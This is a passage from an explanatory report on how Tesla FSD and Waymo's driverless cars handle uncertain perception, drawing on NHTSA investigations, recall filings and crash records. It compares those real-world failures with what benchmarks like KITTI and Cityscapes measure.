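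The agency has been more lenient about the opposite error. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026, the date of the letter, the agency closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low. That is a reason to make alerts sensitive, up to the point where drivers lose trust in them.

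Several of the letter's questions concern what Tesla has told its customers. NHTSA quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches what the system can do. A driver who believes the post is less likely to watch for fog, so the car's warning matters more.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the alert threshold and on false braking. The classifier counts were still due in August. Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, and the public would then see only a redacted version.

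### Waymo cars that noticed and drove on

Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so the software has to respond when its estimates are uncertain. Waymo's recall filings include several cases in which the car detected the danger but responded badly.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed for 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing without stopping. A better uncertainty estimate would not have kept the car out of the water unless the planner had also treated possibly impassable water as a reason to stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

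The recall over school buses was similar. Waymo cars drove past stopped buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* notes that the cars' sensors remained fully functional.

Waymo's failures in construction zones may have had more than one cause. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars entered closed parts of freeways 13 times in April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that the six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, while the seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to the software giving priority to other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had detected the cones.

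With the June remedy, the car now slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is close to a response to uncertainty. Waymo also improved how its cars recognize these zones and how it helps cars remotely. By 29 June, every car capable of driving without a human had the new software.

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless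 vehicles.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and said that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company also maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, which may well be true even if the cars handle one kind of scene poorly. The eleven autumn incidents suggest that the June changes were insufficient, but without the number of construction zones that the cars passed correctly, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the failure rate fell.

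A second recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. One Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### How often the warnings worked

Crash and recall records contain mostly failures. Suppose FSD drives into dense fog 1,000 times and warns the driver in time on 950 of those occasions. The successes produce no crash report, and neither do most of the 50 failures, because the road ahead is empty or the driver brakes anyway. A system that warned the driver only half the time could have the same nine crashes on file if it encountered less fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help with the comparison but would not show how many of those miles were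 driven in fog.

Some crashes are also missing from the record. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that a car sends no data if a crash destroys its communication system. The worst crashes may therefore be the most likely to go unrecorded. Waymo owns its fleet and can inspect every car, so its counts are probably more complete.

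Public versions of the reports leave out much of what an outsider would need to understand a crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise this concern about redacted federal records. A report that FSD or the simpler Autopilot was engaged doesn't establish that either caused the crash. It also doesn't show whether the network misjudged a distance, missed an object, or had low confidence that the rest of the system didn't act on.

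### Recorded errors and benchmark errors

A useful question is which recorded problems would have shown up in a car's depth map or its map of the 19 Cityscapes classes if both maps had been flawless.

| Recorded problem | Flawless class map | Flawless depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars lost or never detected a vehicle ahead | Shows the vehicle | Shows its distance |
| Waymo cars drove between cones into a closed lane | Shows "road"; has no class for cones or closed lanes | Shows the cones as small obstacles |
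| Waymo car entered a flooded road | Probably shows "road", as for a puddle | Shows the distance to the water, not how deep it is |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | Shows a bus, but not that it is letting children out | Shows its distance |
| Waymo car lost sight of an officer directing traffic | Shows a person while visible, but no gesture | Shows the officer's distance while visible |
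| Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV | Shows the child only once in view | Shows the child only once in view |

The last case happened near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Per-pixel uncertainty scores cannot account for a person no sensor can yet see. A careful driver would slow down there because of the school and the parked cars, even if every pixel's uncertainty were low.

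Only the Tesla crashes clearly involve errors of the kind that the two benchmarks measure. Waymo's older recalls may also involve such errors. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, and thin objects are hard for depth completion. At 10 metres, the lines of KITTI's lidar are about 7 centimetres apart, so a taut horizontal chain could hang between two of them. However, Waymo uses a different lidar, and the article's short description doesn't give the cause of the collisions.

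Even the Tesla crashes only partly match the test sets. The public challenges have real fog and artificial lens flares, but none of the image sets described earlier contains airborne dust. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility also leaves out conditions that the car can overcome by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on, but rain and night make up a large part of the bad-weather images that researchers use.

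The largest difference is that KITTI, Cityscapes and the challenges ignore timing. They score each image separately, so a network gets full credit for high uncertainty even if it appears only in the last frame before a collision. NHTSA asked Tesla how many seconds pass between the first sight of a fog bank and the alert. Researchers could test timing on video by comparing the distance to an obstacle when the uncertainty first crosses the alarm threshold with the car's stopping distance.
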